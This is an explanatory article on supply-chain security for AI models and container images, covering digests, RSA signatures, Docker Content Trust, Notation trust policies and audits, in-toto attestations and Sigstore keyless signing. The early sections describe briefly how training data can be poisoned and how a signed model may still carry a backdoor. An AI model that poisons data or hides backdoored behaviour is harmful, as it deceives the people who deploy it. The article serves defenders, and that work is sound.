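# Signing and provenance for AI models, datasets and container images

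## What can be altered between training and use, and what a digital signature proves

An AI system depends on files that several organisations make and pass to one another. These include the datasets a model learns from, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds), and container images, which are packaged filesystems with the program, libraries and settings a workload needs. Engineers call any file or set of files an artifact once someone publishes it for others to use. Anyone who can change an artifact on its way from maker to user can change what the finished system does.

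Software publishers have long dealt with the same problem, mainly in two ways. They sign an artifact by attaching cryptographic data that lets a recipient check who released it and whether anyone has altered it since. They also publish its provenance, a record of where it came from and of the process and inputs that produced it. Engineers have only recently applied these methods to AI. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first stable version of a library for signing models in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*.

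### The path of one model

*Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine learning files, describes a supply chain that runs from collecting a dataset through training and evaluation to deployment. A fuller account, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS. It notes that different teams typically handle the stages and keep the model in separate storage between one stage and the next. An imaginary language model that ends up answering customers' questions for an insurance company would pass through these stages.

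A laboratory begins by crawling the web for text, so anyone who can write to a page that the crawler will visit can add text to the collection. Altering training data to make the model misbehave is called poisoning. The laboratory's data engineers then clean the text, remove duplicates and store the result. Anyone with write access to that storage could alter the data, and so could the maintainers of the software in the cleaning pipeline. Training code draws on sources in set proportions (CoSAI gives the example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums), and someone who edits those proportions changes the model without altering any documents.

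The training team uses the data to produce weights and checkpoints. Checkpoints are intermediate copies of the model, saved so that a later run can resume from them. Administrators of the computing cluster can access all of these files, and an insider could swap the weights after training ends and before release. A person who alters the laboratory's test questions or scoring code can also make a bad model look good.

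Next the laboratory uploads the model to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or NVIDIA NGC that hosts models for download. The hub's operator could then change its copy, and anyone who stole the laboratory's password could replace it. Maruseac and colleagues wrote that open hubs gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what the training team had intended.

A second company downloads the model and fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case insurance claims. This produces new weights, which a new group of people could have tampered with. Someone else, often with no connection to either company, then quantizes the model, storing the weights at lower numerical precision so it takes less memory and costs less to run. That person can sign the quantized file, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the signature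 proves only where the file came from, not that it is a faithful conversion of the weights the laboratory signed.

The quantized model is also uploaded to a hub, and the insurer's engineers download it. They package it in a container image with a program that serves it to users and the model's smaller files, including configuration settings and the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into input text for the model. They push the image to an OCI registry, a server that stores images under the standards of the Open Container Initiative. The insurer's machines fetch the image and load the weights into memory. Anyone who controls the build server or the registry, or who can write to the disk from which those machines load the model, could change the package.

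A vulnerable model can spread to many other projects. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the use of a sentiment classifier on Hugging Face that a public database had flagged because loading it could run arbitrary code. It had more than 655,000 downloads. They found 594 references to it in 449 code repositories, 24 models fine-tuned from it, 82 hosted applications that used it, and five repositories that shipped production container images with the model inside. They also looked for recurring patterns in Python code that used flagged models, starting from 1,156 files, and none of the patterns they found included a check of the model's provenance. These projects all used models with public warnings, so their developers may be less careful than most.

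### Digests and signatures

Checking a file begins with a hash function, which turns input of any length, from one character to a terabyte of weights, into a fixed-length output called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, which people write as 64 hexadecimal digits.

Suppose a settings file contains only the character 0, which stops a program from running code that comes with a model. The file's SHA-256 digest begins 5feceb66. If someone changes the 0 to a 1, only one bit flips, but the digest now begins 6b86b273. The new digest doesn't show how small the change was. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. By brute force, matching a given SHA-256 digest would take about 2^256 attempts, and finding two inputs with the same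 digest would take about 2^128.

A digest by itself gives little protection against an attacker, because whoever can replace a model on a hub can usually replace the digest on the same page. A digital signature removes that weakness. The signer generates a private key, which stays secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. Making a signature requires the private key, but anyone can check it with the public key. Signing tools usually sign the digest instead of the file because the digest is much smaller, as NIST noted in an early version of its hash standard.

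RSA, one of the three methods that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* approved in 2023, shows how this can work. The signer picks two prime numbers p and q and publishes their product n together with a number e. The private key contains a number d such that raising to the power e undoes raising to the power d, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. For a file with digest h, the signature is

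s = h^d mod n,

and the verifier computes s^e mod n and compares the result with a digest freshly made from the file. With absurdly small numbers, let p = 3, q = 11, n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. If the file's digest is 4, the signature is 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The verifier computes 16^3 mod 33 = 4, and the two agree. If an attacker has changed one byte and the digest has become 5, the signature still yields 4, and the check fails.

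To forge a signature for the altered file, the attacker needs d, which anyone can calculate once they have factored n into its primes. This is easy when n is 33, but the standard requires an n of at least 2,048 bits, which nobody knows how to factor on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could factor it, and NIST's *Digital Signatures* page lists two standards from August 2024 that should resist attacks from one. Real RSA signatures also pad the digest before the arithmetic.

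A valid signature shows that the holder of some private key signed the file, but not who that holder is. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and, in NIST's example, claim that the signer was the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, a small file that contains a public key and its owner's identity. A certificate authority signs the certificate after the owner has proved that identity. The verifier already has the authority's public key and uses it to check the certificate, then uses the key in the certificate to check the artifact. The verifier still has to trust the authority and the key's owner, because if the authority certifies an impostor or the owner lets the private key leak, somebody else can make signatures that pass every check.

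According to NIST, when a signature check fails, the verifier may infer only that the signature does not verify with that key and format, and nothing about whether the data is correct. Somebody may have tampered with the file, or the verifier may have fetched the wrong key. NIST's standard leaves the response to each organisation, so a verifier needs a trust policy, a set of rules on which signers to accept for which artifacts and what to do when a check fails.

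### Manifests and container images

A container image stores its filesystem in layers, each an archive of files, and its settings, such as the program to start, in a separate configuration. A short document called the manifest ties them together. Under the OCI image specification, the manifest refers to exactly one configuration and possibly many layers, and it must include the digest of each. A signature on a manifest of a few kilobytes can therefore protect many gigabytes of content. If someone alters a library in one layer, that layer no longer matches its digest in the manifest. If the attacker edits the manifest to match, the manifest's own digest changes and any signature on it fails.

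A model usually consists of several files, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends one signed manifest for all of them. With separate signatures, the consumer would have to fetch and check each one, and the files could become inconsistent with one another. The verifier recomputes the digest of each file on disk and accepts the model only if all the digests match those in the manifest. However, a manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes it as common practice to sign only some files, such as the weights, which leaves templates and other small files open to change.

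### Unchanged, authentic, traceable, safe

People who call a model "verified" may mean any of four separate things: its bytes are unchanged, a particular party signed it, a particular process produced it, or it is safe to use. A valid signature with a sound certificate proves who signed the bytes (authenticity) and that they have not changed since (integrity).

A signature does not show whether anything was altered before signing. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that NCSC NZ and the cyber-security agencies of seven other countries issued in March 2026, warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication. If a stranger poisoned the web pages in the insurer's example, the laboratory would train on them and sign the resulting weights in good faith, and every later check would pass. Google stated a similar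 limit when it presented the model signing library, saying that the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. To reduce the time in which a model can be altered before signing, CoSAI advises producers to sign as soon as possible after creating it. It also advises them to sign again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between, and advises consumers to verify both after download and just before loading.

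Attestations are signed statements about how someone made an artifact. The laboratory's training system might sign a statement that a particular script produced the model with this digest from a dataset with that digest. If the dataset later turns out to contain poisoned data, anyone who kept the statement can find the affected models. But the signature proves only who made the statement, so a false statement also passes verification.

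A signature and a provenance record do not establish that a model is safe. A model with a complete and honest record may still contain a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs an attacker has chosen) that nobody in the supply chain knew about. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A producer can attest to a test score, but the score is evidence only about the inputs in the test.

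### Claims and claimants

CoSAI sorts the claims a party can sign into three kinds. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest. A provenance claim also states the process and inputs that produced the model. A general property claim states some other property of the model, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary software supply chains mostly use integrity and provenance claims, but CoSAI wants property claims too because consumers cannot easily work out how a model behaves. Every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

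A consumer first decides whether to trust the signer, then validates the signature, and only then believes the claim. If the claim proves false, the consumer trusts the signer less. This arrangement needs no central judge of truth, but it depends on people discovering false claims, and some are harder to discover than others. Anyone with the model and the benchmark can rerun a test and expose an invented score, but very few people can repeat a large training run to check whether the producer used the dataset it named.

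For consumers who check signatures and know whose signature to expect, signing eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor, such as a hub, altering a model. But a hub that strips the signature and serves altered weights will still deceive anyone who accepts unsigned models, and the code that Nguyen and colleagues examined suggests that many developers do. CoSAI also writes that signing completely eliminates the risk, which is too strong.

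### How AI files differ from other software

Computing a digest means reading every byte, which takes time when a model fills hundreds of gigabytes. CoSAI therefore suggests hashing the files of a larger model separately and in parallel, and hashing very large files in portions. Separate digests also let a consumer check only the files they will load, which is useful because hubs often offer the same model in several formats.

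A reviewer can read a program's source code and, with more effort, disassemble the compiled version. Model weights can't be reviewed in a comparable way, and Google calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights". According to CoSAI, changing a few weights may have little noticeable effect, but past some threshold such changes can alter the model's behaviour dramatically. NCSC NZ adds that malicious modifications can be hard to detect before testing. Because inspection reveals so little, a consumer has to rely more on evidence about where the file came from.

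That evidence is harder to keep intact for models, because other people routinely modify them. Fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes its bytes, so the original signature no longer verifies, and the failed check doesn't distinguish useful work from sabotage. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning organisations and model optimizers each need to attest to their own contribution. CoSAI likewise treats a consumer who derives a new model as a producer, who should sign the result and can pass on the claims they have verified. In the insurer's case, this requires the cooperation of someone who may be unknown to both companies. If that person quantized the model and signed nothing, the insurer has no signed link from the file it runs to the weights the laboratory released.

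## Signing container images: from Docker Content Trust to the Notary Project

People usually request a container image from a registry by its tag, a readable label such as "latest" or "v1.8". The registry returns the manifest that the tag currently points to. Publishers often move tags to new images to deliver updates, but anyone who takes over the registry or steals the publisher's password can move them too. In 2015 Docker, the company that popularised containers, introduced Docker Content Trust to help users detect such unauthorised changes.

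### Docker Content Trust

Docker Content Trust came out with Docker 1.8 in August 2015. According to InfoQ's *Docker 1.8* (2015), Docker built it on Notary, which implements The Update Framework (TUF), a general design for securing software updates. Content Trust let people download images safely over insecure channels and assured them that they were not receiving an older version with known vulnerabilities.

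An ordinary signature can't give that second assurance, because a publisher's signature on last year's image still verifies today. An attacker who controls the registry can therefore mount a rollback attack, serving the old image with its genuine signature to exploit flaws that the publisher has since fixed.

TUF guards against it by dividing the signing among several keys, and Docker's documentation describes each key's role in Content Trust. The publisher's targets key signed the tags, tying each to the digest of an image. The snapshot key signed the current collection of tags as a whole, so that nobody could combine entries from different dates. The timestamp key stayed on a signing server beside the registry and signed short-lived statements identifying the latest snapshot. A root key certified the other keys, and Docker told publishers to keep it offline. A publisher could also issue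 delegation keys, which let colleagues sign tags without needing the targets key.

If the insurer's engineers had pulled version 1.8 of a model-serving image with Content Trust switched on, their Docker client would have fetched the timestamp statement, checked that it was recent, and followed it to the snapshot and then to the signed list of tags. The client would have found the digest for v1.8 in that list and downloaded the matching image. An attacker who controlled only the registry could not have edited the list without the targets key. Replaying an old list would have failed because it no longer matched the snapshot, and replaying the old snapshot and timestamp statement with it would have failed once that statement expired. If someone had stolen the targets key, the publisher could have used the root key to replace it.

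In early documentation, Docker warned that a publisher who lost the root key would need Docker's support staff to reset the repository. Everyone who had used a signed tag from that repository would also have to take manual action.

### Why Docker retired it

Content Trust was off unless a user set the environment variable DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST to 1. Docker compared enabling it to filtering the registry, since unsigned tags became invisible and the user could pull, run or build only with signed ones. Users who left it off saw every image and had no reason to notice whether it was signed. Publishers had to manage several keys for the few users who checked signatures, and those users lost access to any image the publisher hadn't signed.

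In July 2025, Docker (2025) announced that it would begin retiring Content Trust and reported that fewer than 0.05% of image pulls from Docker Hub, its public registry, used it. Docker also said that use had declined significantly in recent years, so the figure does not reflect its peak popularity. Nobody was actively maintaining the original Notary code any more, and Microsoft had announced that it was dropping support in its own registry.

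Expiring certificates probably explain the timing. The oldest signing certificates for Docker Official Images, a curated set that many other images build on, would start to expire on 8 August 2025, ten years after the launch. Docker's client cached these certificates and never refreshed them, which made replacing them impractical. Pulls of official images would fail for users with Content Trust switched on, and Docker's workaround was to switch it off.

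Docker (2026) extended the retirement to all publishers in June 2026 and set the final shutdown of its Notary service for 8 December 2026. It planned four four-hour outages in July and August, which would expose any automated pipeline that still relied on the service. Ordinary pulls would continue to work. As a replacement, Docker suggested pulling images by digest instead of by tag, which fixes the content but does not prove who published it. To prove who published an image, it recommended the signing tools Cosign, from the Sigstore project, which issues short-lived certificates, and Notation, from the successor to Notary.

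### The redesign

In October 2017, Notary and TUF both moved to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects. Work on a replacement for Notary started in December 2019. In their slides *Notary v2 Outstanding Issues Working Session*, Cormack of Docker and Lasker of Microsoft (2020) proposed storing each signature in the registry as an OCI artifact, next to the image it covers.

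Their proposal addressed a practical problem with Content Trust, which kept signatures on a separate server. Companies often copy an image from a public registry to a private one, test it there, and copy it again to the registry that serves production machines. Notary Project's *Announcing Notation alpha1* explained that, with the new design, the signature could move with the image, and people at each stage could add their own signatures to record their approval. Signing and verifying would need no additional service.

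Notary, the Notary Project and Notation are easy to confuse. Notary is the software from 2015. The Notary Project is the community that now maintains both Notary and the newer work, which includes a set of specifications. Notation is the command-line tool and libraries that implement those specifications. The project describes the new specifications as unrelated to TUF, so Notation has little in common with Notary.

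Developers released the first alpha version in October 2021 and version 1.0 of the specifications and the tool in August 2023. The CNCF declared both ready for production use. Some large publishers adopted Notation soon afterwards. According to the Notary Project, VMware had begun signing its Tanzu application catalogue with it by December 2023, and Bitnami had begun signing its Docker Hub images with it by March 2024.

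### What a Notation signature contains

Suppose a software company supplies the insurer with its model-serving image and signs it with Notation. The tool starts by building a payload, a small JSON document that describes the image's manifest:

```json
{
  "targetArtifact": {
    "mediaType": "application/vnd.oci.image.manifest.v1+json",
    "digest": "sha256:73c80393...",
    "size": 16724
  }
}
```

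The dots stand for the rest of the digest. The media type identifies the target as an image manifest, and the size is the manifest's length in bytes. These few lines cover the whole image through the manifest. The signer can also add annotations, such as a build number.

Notation then adds signed attributes, which a verifier needs to judge the signature. Notary Project's *Signature Specification* requires the payload's content type and the signing scheme, which determines what other attributes must be present. Under the usual scheme, these include the signing time according to the signer's own clock. The signer may also set an expiry date, a "best by use" date for the artifact, but Notation doesn't set one by default. A verifier must reject the signature if it can't process an attribute marked "critical".

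In the specification's notation, the finished envelope is

e = {m, v, u, s},

where m is the payload, v the signed attributes, u the unsigned attributes, and s the signature computed with the private key over m and v together. Changing the digest in m or the expiry date in v therefore makes s fail.

The type and size of the signer's key determine the signature algorithm. For example, a 2,048-bit RSA key is always used with SHA-256 and a 4,096-bit one with SHA-512, so nobody can undermine the check by naming a weaker algorithm in the envelope. The specification also allows elliptic-curve keys of 256 bits or more and forbids certificates that rely on SHA-1, a broken hash function.

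The unsigned part, u, holds the certificate chain. It starts with the signer's certificate, continues with those of any intermediate authorities, and ends with a root certificate, which the top authority issues to itself. The chain doesn't need to be signed again because each certificate already carries its issuer's signature, and if an attacker swapped in a certificate for a different key, s would no longer verify. Anyone can create a root certificate, so the verifier checks the root against its own list.

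Notation can write the envelope in either of two standard formats, JWS or COSE. JWS is a form of JSON, which suits web software, while COSE is a compact binary format that also works on low-powered devices. Both formats contain the same attributes.

Under Content Trust, the publisher signed a statement that the tag v1.8 meant a certain digest, whereas a Notation signature covers the digest and doesn't have to include a tag. If the supplier also signed version 1.2 two years ago, an attacker who controls the registry can point the tag v1.8 at that older image, and the old signature will verify. An expiry date limits how long this works, if the signer sets one and the verifier enforces it. The redesign thus gave up some of the rollback protection that had been a selling point of Content Trust. Pulling by digest avoids the problem, but then the user needs a trustworthy way to learn the right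 digest.

### Where the signature goes

Notation uploads the envelope to the registry and creates a signature manifest for it. The type of the manifest's configuration entry marks it as a Notary Project signature, and its single layer is the envelope. Its "subject" field contains the digest of the image's manifest, and an annotation lists the SHA-256 fingerprints of the certificates in the chain.

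Because the link runs only from the signature to the image, signing doesn't change the image's bytes or digest, and references to that digest in deployment files keep working. Any number of parties can sign the same image, even years after its release. If the insurer's security team tests and approves the supplier's image, the team can add a signature without the supplier's help.

To find the signatures, a verifier uses a standard interface called the Referrers API to ask the registry for everything whose subject is the image. It can use the fingerprints to discard signatures from irrelevant signers before downloading them. By default, version 1 of Notation recorded the signatures under a tag derived from the image's digest, an older method that also works on registries without this interface.

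A hostile registry can hide or delete an image's signature, but the image then fails verification for any user who requires one. The registry can also tie up a verifier by serving an excessive number of signatures. ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for github.com/notaryproject/notation in go* includes two advisories on this kind of attack, from shortly before version 1.0.

### Trust stores and trust policies

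Verification depends on two things that the insurer must set up in advance. A trust store is a named collection of root certificates that it has decided to rely on. The trust policy is a file that connects those certificates to particular images. A short one could look like this:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "trustPolicies": [
    {
      "name": "model-server",
      "registryScopes": [
        "registry.insurer.example/model-server"
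      ],
      "signatureVerification": { "level": "strict" },
      "trustStores": [
        "ca:supplier-roots",
        "tsa:timestamp-roots"
      ],
      "trustedIdentities": [
        "x509.subject: C=US, ST=WA, O=Example Software"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The registry scope limits this statement to one repository. An asterisk as the scope would apply it to every image that no other statement covers. If no statement applies to an image, the code in Debian's *oci.go*, part of Notation's library, returns an error instead of letting the image through.

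"ca:supplier-roots" refers to the store of certificate authorities that may vouch for the signer, and "tsa:timestamp-roots" to a store of timestamp authorities, which confirm when a signature existed. The trusted identity matters because one authority may issue certificates to thousands of organisations. If that field contained an asterisk, the insurer would accept a signature from any of them. Here it accepts only a certificate whose subject includes the organisation Example Software in the US state of Washington.

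When someone runs the verification command, Notation finds the statement that applies, fetches the signatures and tests them. There are five checks:

- For integrity, it recomputes the signature over the payload and attributes, and confirms that the digest in the payload is that of the image in question.
- For authenticity, it checks that the certificate chain ends at a root in the trust store and that the signer is one of the trusted identities.
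- The timestamp check asks whether the certificates were valid when the signer used them.
- The expiry check compares the signer's "best by use" date, if there is one, with today's.
- The revocation check asks whether an authority has withdrawn any certificate in the chain.

Notation accepts an image if any signature it tries passes verification, so the insurer cannot use a simple policy like this one to require signatures from both its supplier and its own security team.

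The level determines what happens when a check fails. *Play with Trust Policies*, a working note by a maintainer, explains that Notation either enforces a check, so a failure stops verification, or only logs the result.

| Level | Integrity | Authenticity | Timestamp | Expiry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict | enforced | enforced | enforced | enforced | enforced |
| permissive | enforced | enforced | logged | logged | logged |
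| audit | enforced | logged | logged | logged | logged |
| skip | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |

Notary Project's *Create a trust policy and verify artifacts* demonstrates the difference between "strict" and "permissive" policies with a certificate that expires after 30 seconds. The image fails verification under "strict". After the user changes that word in the policy to "permissive", Notation only logs the expired certificate.

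That leniency helps when a company must deploy something urgently and a certificate has just expired. It also removes the main defence against rollback. According to one of the advisories in the ecosyste.ms list, a permissive policy lets a compromised registry serve old images even though their signatures have expired. "Audit" accepts even a signature from a complete stranger and only records it in the log. It suits a trial period, when a company is finding out which of its images would fail before it starts blocking them.

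A user can also keep a level but override one check, for instance by skipping the revocation check on a network that cannot reach the certificate authority. Pulling an image does not trigger these checks, so someone has to run the command or connect Notation to software such as Ratify that checks images before a cluster starts them.

### Timestamps and revocation

In version 1.0, an otherwise valid image would begin to fail verification under "strict" on the day its signer's certificate expired. Certificates often expire after a year or so, and without outside evidence of when a signature was made, every certificate in the chain has to be valid at the moment of verification. The signing time in the envelope can't be trusted, since a signer can set their computer's clock to any date. Someone who found an expired key could sign with it and claim to have done so before it expired.

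In August 2024, Notation 1.2 added timestamps that follow the internet standard RFC 3161. After signing, Notation sends a digest of the signature to a timestamp authority, a third party such as DigiCert or GlobalSign. The request includes a nonce, a number used only once, so that nobody can answer with an old reply. The authority adds the current time, signs the result and sends it back, and Notation stores this countersignature in the unsigned part of the envelope.

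The countersignature proves only that the signature existed before the stated time. If the certificate was still valid at that time, the signer must have used the key before the certificate expired, so the signature can remain valid after expiry. Someone who steals an expired key can't get a backdated timestamp from an honest authority. Timestamps reintroduce an outside service, which the design was meant to avoid, but only for signers who choose to use them. A different signing scheme needs no countersignature because a trusted signing service includes an authenticated time in the signed attributes.

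If someone steals a key that is still valid for months, its owner can ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate rather than wait for it to expire. Verifiers then need a way to learn that it has been revoked. Notation first supported a protocol called OCSP, in which the verifier asks the authority's server about one certificate at a time. Version 1.3, released in January 2025, added support for certificate revocation lists, which are signed files listing all the certificates an authority has withdrawn. According to CNCF's release announcement, Notation tries OCSP first and uses the list if OCSP is unavailable, and trust policies enforce revocation checking by default. Notation also keeps copies of the lists so that it doesn't have to download them for each image.

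### What auditors found

Ada Logics, a security firm, audited Notation in early 2023, before version 1.0. It reported seven issues, one of them of high severity, and CNCF (2023) wrote that the maintainers had fixed them all. The high-severity issue concerned the descriptor, the combination of media type, digest and size that goes into the payload. Notation fetched descriptors from the registry without verifying them. According to OSTIF, the fund that arranged the audit, this meant a malicious registry could trick a user into signing or approving the wrong artifact. The flaw was not in the cryptography, but it left users relying on the registry, which signatures are meant to make unnecessary. The fix was to check the descriptor against what the user had asked for.

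The French firm Quarkslab then spent 25 days auditing the timestamp and revocation features. *The Notary Project Security Audit* (Goudarzi and Rolland, 2025) lists 11 findings: one of medium severity, one of low severity, and nine classed as informative. The medium and low findings received entries in the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

The medium-severity vulnerability, CVE-2024-56138, was in the timestamp code. When Notation received a countersignature while signing, it didn't check whether the timestamp authority's certificates had been revoked. A signer could therefore have accepted a timestamp from an authority whose key had leaked, which would undermine the only evidence of signing time that the signer cannot fake. The low-severity vulnerability, CVE-2024-51491, was a crash. Notation wrote each revocation list to a temporary folder, then tried to move it to the cache by renaming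 it, which fails on the many Linux systems that keep those two folders on separate file systems.

One of the findings rated informative deserves more attention than its rating suggests. According to the audit summary by Goudarzi, Rolland and Tofighi Shirazi (2025), when a certificate had neither OCSP nor a revocation list available, Notation classed it as non-revocable and raised no error, even under "strict". A company that runs its own certificate authority without setting up either could therefore believe it was checking for revocation when no check was possible. The auditors recommended raising an error in strict mode, or at least logging a warning.

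Goudarzi and Rolland judged that only one of their findings might pose an immediate risk, and they praised how carefully the developers had followed the relevant standards. They also said the developers took all the reported issues into account. This favourable result applies to a small part of the code, since Quarkslab looked at only two new features. The firm also warns in its report that the tests were not necessarily exhaustive. Woeste (2025), in *Notary Project completes its second audit*, counts this as the third audit overall because another firm examined the original Notary in 2018.

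### Version 2, and what the design leaves out

Until 2025 Notation could sign only OCI artifacts. Notary Project's *Announcing Notation v2.0.0-alpha.1 to enable signing and verification* presented the first alpha of version 2 on 18 March 2025. The alpha can sign any file, such as an archive, a software inventory or, in principle, a file of model weights. The payload has the same fields as before, but the digest is of the file itself instead of a manifest. Notation saves the envelope as a separate file, which the publisher can send by any route, and has a separate trust policy for files signed this way. The alpha also makes the Referrers API the default for images and can update a revocation list by downloading only the recent changes.

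Version 2 does not appear to have reached a stable release. Debian's *News for package golang-github-notaryproject-notation* lists a July 2026 upload that was still version 1.3.2, which dates from April 2025. Microsoft's package manager for Windows was installing the same version in June 2026. The project is still active, since API Evangelist, a catalogue of developer tools, recorded a change to Notation's code on 3 August 2026. But a company that wants to sign loose files with a stable version of Notation has been waiting for well over a year.

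Notation also keeps no public record of signatures. Suppose a thief copies the supplier's private key and signs an altered image for the insurer. The certificate is genuine and the identity is on the trusted list, so the image passes under "strict". The supplier has nowhere to look for signatures it didn't make, and the only copy of the thief's signature may be in the insurer's private registry. Cosign uploads each signature by default to Rekor, a transparency log (a public, append-only record) that the supplier could search for misuse of its identity.

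A stolen key keeps working until the certificate authority revokes its certificate or the certificate expires, and the supplier can't ask for revocation until it notices the theft. Verifiers at the "permissive" and "audit" levels would log the revocation but still accept the image. Keeping the key in a hardware module or a cloud key service, which Notation supports through plugins, makes it much harder to copy, but an intruder who has broken into the supplier's build system could still ask the service to sign something.

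Certificates are also an obstacle for smaller publishers. Cormack and Lasker acknowledged in 2020 that the kind of certificate their prototype used was not widely accessible outside large organisations, and that signers had no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates automatically. API Evangelist advised in 2026 that Notation suits organisations that already have a certificate authority and intend to keep it. Banks and insurers usually fit that description, but a volunteer who quantizes a model at home and uploads it to a hub almost certainly does not. The volunteer could create a root certificate for free, but strangers would have no reason to add it to their trust stores.

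## Signing without long-lived keys, and signed statements about how software was built

A Notation signature doesn't show how a supplier built an image, and the supplier has to keep a private key safe for as long as the key's certificate is valid. The in-toto and SLSA projects provide signed records of how software is built, and Sigstore lets people sign without storing a key.

### A signed record of every step

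Attackers redirected downloads of the Linux Mint operating system to an altered disk image. The image's packages were all signed, but that didn't help users who never checked the image as a whole. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to argue that securing each step of production separately leaves gaps between the steps.

With in-toto, a project's owner writes and signs a layout, a file that lists the steps, the public keys of the people or machines allowed to perform each one, and rules about which files each step may use and produce. In the paper's example, the first step tags a release and produces a source file, foo.c, and a translation file, foo.po. The second compiles foo.c into a program, and the third packages the program with the translation. Whoever performs a step signs a record called a link, which lists the digests of the files they used (the materials)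 and the files they produced (the products).

The user's software first checks the owner's signature on the layout and the layout's expiry date. For each step, it discards any link that an authorised key didn't sign and checks that enough links remain. It then compares digests across steps. For example, the layout might require the foo.c that went into the build to match the foo.c that came out of tagging, so verification would fail if an intruder swapped the file in between. Lastly, the software runs any inspections the layout specifies, such as unpacking the finished package to look for files that shouldn't be there.

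An attacker who steals the build server's key can still sign a link for a backdoored program. The owner can guard against this by setting a threshold, such as requiring two independent builders to report the same output. The key for a testing step is less useful to a thief because it only allows them to fake a test result. The owner's key is the worst to lose because it allows a thief to rewrite the layout, and the paper recommends keeping it offline.

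Torres-Arias and colleagues judged which of 30 attacks from 2010 to 2019 three existing in-toto deployments would have caught. In 23 cases the attackers had used no stolen keys, and all three deployments would have detected the tampering. The other seven cases showed the value of thresholds. A deployment without them would have missed five of the seven, catching 25 of the 30 attacks (83%). One in which several parties rebuilt Debian's packages would have caught 27 (90%), and one at the monitoring company Datadog would have caught all 30. In-toto's own designers made these judgments on paper and assumed that every project had a well-written layout and that users checked it, so the percentages are best read as upper limits.

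### Statements and envelopes

A link can describe only a production step. The in-toto project later defined a more general format that can hold any claim about an artifact. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives it four fields: the version of the format, the subject (one or more artifacts, identified by digest), the predicate type (what kind of claim this is) and the predicate (the claim itself). A statement about the insurer's model-serving image might look like this, with plain words in place of the web-style identifiers that a real one contains:

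```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "model-server",
      "digest": { "sha256": "73c80393..." }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {
          "uri": "the supplier's source repository",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "1f0c9a27..." }
        }
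      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "the hosted build service" }
    }
  }
}
```

The predicate here is build provenance, which identifies the exact version of the source code (the commit) and the service that built the image. With a different predicate type, the same format could hold a vulnerability scan or a test score.

Verifiers match the subject only by digest, so a renamed image still matches its statement. If a statement lists digests from several hash functions, a match on any one is enough. An attacker could exploit the weakest function, so the specification tells producers and consumers to agree on which functions are acceptable.

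The statement usually travels inside a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which has fields for the payload, the payload's type and one or more signatures. The signer doesn't sign the payload alone. According to Sigstore's *package dsse*, the signature covers a string that joins the type and the payload and puts the length of each in front of it. For an in-toto payload consisting only of the two characters {}, that string would be

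DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 2 {}

where 28 is the number of characters in the type. Signing the type stops an attacker from relabelling a message so that a program interprets it as something else, and the lengths fix where the type ends and the payload begins.

This protection depends on every library building the string correctly. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-48758* describes a flaw in Sigstore's JavaScript library, which converted the string to bytes with the wrong text encoding. An attacker could change the payload type after signing without invalidating the signature. The developers have fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 5.4 out of 10.

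A false or incomplete statement still verifies if its envelope is correctly formed and signed. Kainan and Hershman (2026) note in *Agentic process evidence* that the signature doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact.

### Signing with a login

Storing keys is one of the main burdens of ordinary signing. According to Sigstore's documentation, signers have difficulty proving that a key is theirs, keeping it from being stolen or lost, and convincing users to accept a new one after a theft. Sigstore, a free service run by its community, replaces the stored key with an account that the signer already has. Its certificate authority, Fulcio, and its transparency log, Rekor, became generally available in October 2022, according to Google's *Sigstore project announces general availability and v1.0 releases* (2022).

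Suppose the supplier builds its image on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs, or workflows. At the end of the build, the workflow runs Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, and four things happen:

1. Cosign generates a new key pair, and GitHub issues the workflow a token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository, branch and workflow file is running. (A person signing by hand would log in through a browser instead, for instance with a Google account.)
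2. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow's identity. DevToCash's *Cosign Keyless Signing in GitHub Actions* (2026) gives the certificate's lifetime as ten minutes.
3. Cosign signs the image's digest and discards the private key.
4. Cosign uploads the signature and certificate to Rekor, which adds them to its log and returns a proof that it has done so. Since version 2 of Rekor, a separate timestamp authority confirms the time.

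When the insurer's engineers verify the image months later, the certificate has expired. Cosign can still accept the signature because the timestamp shows that it existed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. Cosign also checks the signature against the certificate, the certificate against Fulcio's root, and the proof against Rekor's public key. Sigstore distributes its root keys through TUF, the update framework behind Docker Content Trust.

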